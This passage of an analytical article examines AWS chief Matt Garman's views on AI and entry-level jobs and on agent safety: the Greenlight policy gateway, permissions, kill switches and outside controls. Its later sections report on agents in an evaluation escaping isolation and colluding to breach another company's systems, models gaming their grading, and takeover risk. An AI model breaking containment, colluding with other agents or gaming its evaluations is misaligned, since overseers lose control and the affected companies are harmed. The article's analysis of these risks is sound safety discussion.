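- In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics (2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

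A weak economy would also make employers cautious, so the Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring. But the American and French studies compare young people in work that is more and less exposed to AI, and a general slowdown does not easily explain the differences they found. Some of these young people will have found other kinds of work, so the 19% gap does not mean that 19% of them are unemployed. On balance, the studies support Garman's view that AI has not destroyed jobs on a large scale, but they give less reason to think that employers share his enthusiasm for junior staff.

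### Why he wants companies to keep hiring juniors

Garman made his best-known remark on the subject in an August 2025 podcast interview, where he described meeting business leaders who thought AI could replace all their junior people. Willison (2025) quotes his reply as "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", while most outlets used the slightly milder version in the title of Shibu (2025), *‘One of the Dumbest Things I’ve Ever Heard’*. When an interviewer asked him about the remark that December, Garman said he had been talking specifically about software developers but thought the point applied to many other jobs, according to the transcript quoted in Nashville Software School's *Kent Beck and Matt Garman Make the Case for Hiring Junior Talent* (2025).

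He argues that junior employees are a company's cheapest, so replacing them first saves the least money. They are also the most eager users of AI tools and, as he told Newton, they "haven't learned bad habits". Most importantly, they later become a company's experienced staff. If a company stops hiring them, in a decade nobody will have learned the business, and "at some point that whole thing explodes on itself", he told WIRED. Garman himself started at Amazon as an intern.

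Garman's point about cost is weaker than it sounds because he compares junior employees with senior ones. An employer deciding whether to hire a graduate will compare the graduate with an AI tool that does the same tasks, and the tool may be far cheaper.

His point about training future staff is much better, though it applies more strongly to an industry than to one company. A single firm can leave the training to others and hire their people later, but if every firm does this, experienced staff become scarce. Large employers have the most reason to avoid that, and some agree with Garman. Fore reports that IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring. The IT company Cognizant hired 20,000 graduates in 2025 and expected to hire more in 2026. But Shibu noted that Meta and Microsoft had slowed their hiring of recent graduates.

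The French figures are what one would expect if many employers were ignoring his advice. A company can avoid layoffs by hiring fewer young people instead, and the damage to its supply of experienced workers will not show for years.

### Could half of entry-level office jobs disappear?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. When Newton raised this, Garman replied that half of white-collar jobs may change, but that "'wipe out' and 'change' are different". As an example, he said Excel eliminated the work of people who did calculations by hand, but they learned to use computers and had jobs again.

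Newton pointed out that new technology does not always replace the jobs it eliminates. Spreadsheets are said to have eliminated about 400,000 bookkeeping clerk jobs while creating 600,000 jobs for accountants, but word processors forced whole pools of typists to find other work. Even the spreadsheet example is less reassuring for the clerks, who could not become accountants overnight. Garman said he did not know how many of today's occupations had closely related jobs that workers could move into.

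Excel made calculation easier, which made more analysis worthwhile, but people still had to do that analysis. AI may be able to do much of both the old work and the new, and the comparison with Excel does not account for this.

Garman's best example of AI creating demand was a large insurer that used to have a 60-to-90-day claims backlog. With agents, it pays customers much sooner and is winning new business as a result. That is a real benefit, but if the new customers come from slower insurers, the industry may still need fewer people to process claims.

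He also argued that mass job loss would defeat itself. If half of jobs disappeared, he told Newton, "the whole economy collapses on itself", there would be no AI, and people would have to go back to their old jobs. "The math doesn't work out," he said. There is something in this, because companies need customers and most customers pay with their wages. But the argument has several problems:

- Amodei was talking about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is a much smaller number than half of all jobs.
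- A result can be terrible for everyone and still happen. A company that replaces its staff keeps all the savings, while the loss of their spending is spread over the whole economy. No single company has a reason to stop.
- The income does not simply vanish. More of it goes to the owners of companies, who can spend or invest it, and governments can tax it and pay it out to people without work. The economy could keep running with far fewer people in jobs.
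- Even if the economy did correct itself, it might do so only after years of hardship. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the economy did not recover by undoing the technology of the time.

The argument is a good reason to fear mass job loss, and a poor reason to think it impossible.

So far, Garman's predictions have held up better than the pessimists'. Fore quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that he was "delighted to be wrong" and had expected more entry-level office jobs to be gone by now. However, the five years in Amodei's prediction have not yet passed, and Garman has become a little more cautious in public. In the spring of 2026, he said that he saw "the exact inverse" of AI taking jobs. In December, he told the news agency AFP that companies that stopped hiring juniors would run out of new ideas, but acknowledged that not everyone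 would make the transition, according to La Nación's *Amazon advierte que reemplazar a empleados jóvenes por inteligencia artificial* (2026).

### Amazon's own hiring and cuts

Garman's favourite evidence is Amazon's plan to take on 11,000 interns and recent graduates in 2026. Amazon confirmed to CRN that it expected more than 11,000 interns and early-career software engineers worldwide. Interns usually stay for only a few months, so the number of lasting jobs is smaller. It is also hard to judge the hiring trend without comparable figures for earlier years.

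Over roughly the same period, Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs. It announced 14,000 cuts in October 2025, and *They come in with an energy and excitement* (Hale, 2026) reports another 16,000 in early 2026. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees at the end of 2025, so it cut about one corporate job in twelve.

Amazon says it made the cuts to reduce bureaucracy. Jassy said the first round was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed it to culture. Most of the 14,000 jobs were in middle management, which partly supports this. He also said the cuts were not really about money. Even if each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, the saving would be $6 billion, about 3% of what Amazon plans to spend on equipment and property in 2026. But in the memo announcing the October cuts, Amazon also gave AI as a reason for working in leaner teams, so AI was at least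 part of its thinking.

Jassy has been franker than Garman, writing in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would "reduce our total corporate workforce". Their statements can both be true if Amazon keeps hiring developers but employs fewer managers and administrators. AI would still have eliminated jobs, and growing demand for software engineers would not help the people who lost them. Amazon is also automating its warehouses. Rogelberg cites a New York Times report that the company aimed to automate 75% of its work and avoid hiring for about 600,000 jobs.

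AWS sells this kind of automation to other employers. In April 2026 it launched Amazon Connect Talent, an AI recruiter that schedules calls with job candidates and interviews them by voice at any hour, without a human recruiter.

Newton suggested that this came close to automating a whole job. Garman answered that recruiters would rather look for talented people and help candidates than type in details and send emails about interview times. That is surely true, but interviewing is a central part of recruiting, and Connect Talent does that too. Garman said that AWS would "find other things for those folks to do", and then, more bluntly than he usually talks about AI and work, that the product "absolutely is automating away jobs and replacing them with new things to do." Amazon can promise its own recruiters other work, but it can't make that promise on behalf of the companies that buy Connect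 Talent, some of which will want it so that they can employ fewer recruiters.

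## How does he think AI agents should be made safe?

An agent that handles insurance claims or interviews job candidates needs access to a company's systems. At the 2026 conference, Garman told Furrier (2026), in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, that "we think about agents as the customers", and he called them "the super users of the cloud today".

Garman argues that agents use AWS differently from people. A human analyst investigating a fall in sales runs a query, reads the result and decides what to look at next. An agent can split the same question into thousands of queries, run them all at once, then run more to fill the gaps. It may need a server for only a few seconds, so a long wait for one to start would waste most of the benefit. Garman said agents "want their compute infrastructure in milliseconds".

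Garman had promoted tools for building agents in 2025, but he was now more concerned that companies did not trust the agents they had. Albertson reports that he told the audience that if this continues, "you are only going to use them for small tasks".

Many companies have a person approve an agent's important decisions. That is too slow for the kind of work Garman describes, because someone spending 30 seconds on each of 1,000 queries would need more than eight hours. Amazon says people are also bad at it because they stop paying attention, as The Next Web reported in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

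Garman also argued that small errors add up. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes him as saying that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps. The exact figure is about 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and an error rate of 0.01% would raise it to about 90%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Agents often notice and fix their mistakes, so the calculation is too pessimistic for much of their work, but it is a fair warning about steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money to a stranger.

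### Why he would not rely on a kill switch

Garman set out his views on safety in a 1,300-word blog post on November 23, 2026, eight days before AWS launched Greenlight. Bensinger (2026) reported on the post for Reuters in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches*. Garman wrote that companies earn trust by engineering systems "so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them", not "by making promises about our intentions".

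Garman wants companies to treat AI the way cloud companies already treat ordinary software. AWS runs programs written by millions of strangers, some of whom are careless or criminal. It can't judge everyone's intentions, so it separates customers' programs to stop one from reading another's data.

He thinks this matters more than a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes kill switches as systems that let an organisation quickly shut down processes it believes are contributing to ongoing harm. Garman compared them to a car's emergency brake, which drivers keep as a last resort while relying on the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension.

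He is right that a kill switch is a poor main defence. Someone has to notice the harm before using it, and a fast agent may have finished acting by then. That is a reason to have other protections alongside a working switch. Emergency shutdown systems are widespread in industrial safety, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, and are part of good engineering at refineries and chemical plants, for example.

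Shutting down an AI model is also harder than the comparison with a car suggests. A car has a built-in emergency brake, but copies of one AI model may be running in many data centres owned by different companies. Shutting them all down would take planning and practice, and AWS would have to help with any copies on its servers.

Garman wrote that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and in many cases far fewer. For example, a customer service manager may be able to delete accounts, but an agent that answers the manager's email doesn't need to. Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS, said at the conference that "an agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," Albertson reports.

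The operator's permissions are a generous upper limit, though. Companies give senior engineers wide access partly because they trust the engineers' judgement, and partly because one person can do only limited damage in an afternoon. An agent with the same access could do far more before anyone noticed. Garman recommends much tighter limits for many cases, and those should probably be the default.

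He also wrote that developers should stress-test the controls on their models, because AI sometimes acts in unexpected ways, and that AI labs should monitor their models continuously. But he also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI, according to the headline of *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026).

It is less clear whether he thinks developers should ever stop making new models. Bensinger reports Garman's warning that "hype" around AI safety can distract leaders from building software that acts responsibly. Bensinger's next sentence paraphrases him: "He said that might include halting production of new models", even though others release models without proper testing or with poor safeguards.

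The word "that" could refer to building responsible software, in which case Garman was saying that a developer may have to stop even when its competitors carry on. It could also refer to the distraction, in which case he was dismissing a halt as a product of the hype. The first reading would fit Amazon's earlier statement that labs should release models only when they are safe, and the second would fit his impatience with hype. The paraphrase is too ambiguous to count him as a supporter or an opponent of a pause.

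### How Greenlight checks an agent

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview on December 1, 2026, puts much of this into practice. Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle complaints and limits refunds to $200. A customer tells a sad story to persuade the agent to pay $201. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, the model may approve the refund, because everything else in the conversation also affects its response.

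With Greenlight, the agent can't make the payment directly. It has to send a request with the order number and the amount to a gateway, a separate program that stands between the agent and its tools. The gateway compares 201 with 200 and blocks the payment. The customer's story doesn't affect this check.

Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes how a company sets this up:

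1. Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination by default, and the company's staff choose which ones to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material such as the company's procedures, security standards and records of what its agents have done.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something it should not.
4. Staff see which recorded actions a proposed rule would have blocked, and decide whether to approve it.
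5. The gateway enforces the approved rules outside the agent's own software, so the agent cannot change them.

Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), thinks Greenlight's real advance is that it checks the rules themselves before they take effect. Any programmer could write a check that blocks a $201 refund, and companies could already buy or download tools that enforce rules from outside the agent. Dickson names an earlier AWS product, AgentCore Policy, and a free toolkit from Microsoft.

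A programmer testing the refund limit might try $50, $199 and $201, but a proof covers every amount at once. It treats the amount as an unknown number, x, and a program called a solver searches for a value of x that is more than 200 and that the gateway allows. If the gateway allows x only when it is 200 or less, no number can meet both conditions, so the solver has ruled out every refund above the limit without trying any of them.

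The same method works for sequences of actions. If the shop requires an identity check before any refund, the solver looks for a series of steps that reaches the refund without the check. According to Dickson, Greenlight also finds permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For instance, an agent that can read customer records and email anyone could leak the records.

AWS has more than a decade of experience with automated reasoning, which it uses, among other things, to check whether any combination of settings would leave a customer's stored files open to the internet. That question has a precise answer, but many business rules are much vaguer.

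Other new features help companies find out which agent did what. AWS has previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company, plans to use Greenlight to record why its agents made each decision.

### What the proof leaves out

Garman said in the keynote that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break "a specified rule", Mzekandaba reports. The important word is "specified". The shop's simple limit on each refund would leave plenty of ways to lose money:

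| What the agent tries to do | Does the $200 limit stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $201 | Yes | The amount is over the limit |
| Refund $150 twice for the same order | No | Each payment is under the limit, so the shop needs a rule about the total |
| Refund $150 and add $100 in store credit | No | Store credit goes through a different tool, which needs its own rule |
| Refund $150 to an impostor who passed a faulty identity check | No | The proof assumes that the check gave the right answer |
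| Refund $150 for goods that arrived in perfect condition | No | The limit covers the amount, not whether the customer deserves it |

Greenlight can handle some of these cases if someone thinks of them. Dickson notes that its rules can depend on what has already happened during a task, so the shop could limit the total refund for an order. A proof can't make a faulty identity check reliable, though, and Dickson says AWS openly discloses such assumptions in its documentation. AWS also warns there that Greenlight checks permissions only for the gateway the customer specifies and does not confirm that the agent can't reach another one.

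The language model that turns the company's ordinary English into formal rules can also misinterpret it, and the proof then applies to whatever the model wrote. Dickson thinks mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Staff have to catch any mistakes when they approve the rules, and Amazon itself thinks people are unreliable reviewers. Still, carefully reviewing a set of rules once is much easier than approving thousands of actions a day.

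Some instructions may never become precise rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, contrasts a refund limit with an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers, which a person has to interpret. He would also ask AWS what happens when an agent attempts something that no rule covers. The default settings partly address this by blocking any tool that the company has not approved. Unexpected uses of an approved tool are harder to prevent, since an agent with permission to email customers could still send them bad legal advice.

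Greenlight does not solve Garman's arithmetic problem either, because an agent can obey every rule and still book a flight to the wrong city. An agent that fails on 63% of long tasks will still fail on many of them, although its failures should do less damage.

Amazon's experience with its own agents also suggests that limits work better when agents are told the reasons for them. The Next Web reports that Amazon limits its agents in layers, with a fixed ban on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent and narrower permissions for each task. Amazon's Eric Brandwine said the company got "dramatically better results" when it also told an agent why it could not do something.

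AWS has a commercial reason to favour this approach. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, argues that AWS wants to govern the work agents do as well as supply the computing. A company that has turned thousands of its policies into Greenlight rules may find it hard to leave AWS, and Bellamkonda notes that AWS has not said whether customers will be able to move the rules to another provider. Garman was recommending the kind of product that AWS was about to launch, though that doesn't make his advice wrong.

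### Would this contain a dangerous AI?

The main advantage of Garman's approach is that developers don't need to know why an agent acts as it does. The gateway blocks a $201 refund whether the agent made a mistake, was tricked by a customer or was deliberately stealing. This matters because developers still have no reliable way to determine a model's motives, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently at work. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent safety, sums up the idea in the title of a blog post, *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026).

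Isolation only works, however, if agents can't break out of it. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation worked together to break into another company's systems, as the independent evaluator METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). Garman could reasonably answer that this shows the need for better engineering. But he wants controls that work "regardless of what's running inside them", and no control can do that if the agent inside is good enough at finding security flaws. The incident also strengthens the case for a kill switch, because a last resort is most valuable when the main protections have failed.

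Greenlight would be of limited help with groups of agents for now, though Pogorelec reports that AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems. Rules for a single agent may miss harm that several agents cause together, just as a limit on each refund doesn't cap the total amount refunded.

Some researchers fear an AI takeover, which would be much worse than a security breach. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

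Permissions may not protect people from that danger, because people decide how much permission to give. A company that sees its agents working well will be tempted to give them more authority, particularly if its competitors already have. Over time, AI could gain a great deal of power without breaking any rules. Developers also use agents to help build new models, and an agent with permission to do that work could influence its successors. The aims of systems with such power or influence would matter very much.

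The protections also cover only agents that people choose to put behind them. Someone who runs an open-weight model, such as Amazon's Ergo, on their own machines can leave Greenlight out.

Garman's approach is a good way to protect a business from the agents it uses today, and it would make some kinds of takeover harder. It is not enough to deal with Christiano's warning. Outside controls can limit the damage from a badly trained model and give people more time, but someone still has to work out how to train models that need less containment.

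### What Amazon has promised

Amazon's official policy covers some risks that permissions for agents do not. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework sets out how the company will stop its most advanced models from exposing capabilities that could create severe risks. In a report published by the OECD, Amazon says it tests its Nova models against the framework's "Critical Capability Thresholds" by assessing their maximum capabilities, and puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches one.

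Amazon's commitment goes beyond controlling an agent's actions. A model capable of helping an amateur make a biological weapon could do so just by answering questions, without using any tool that a gateway could block. The developer has to find that ability before release and make sure the model will not provide the help. If the safeguards are not ready, the commitment means holding the model back, which is a limited kind of halt.

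The framework covers models that Amazon develops. For other companies' models on Bedrock, AWS depends heavily on the developers' own testing. Bensinger reports that Amazon had already called for more rigorous AI testing when Garman wrote his post. This position is sensible for a company that sells so many other companies' models, but a general call for testing is much weaker than refusing to sell a model that hasn't been tested enough.

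Amazon does not appear to have joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

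Garman does not seem to have taken a public position on the accord or on whether governments should regulate AI. But his argument makes a good case for outside audits. If promises about intentions are not enough to earn trust, customers and the public need someone other than the seller to check that the controls work.
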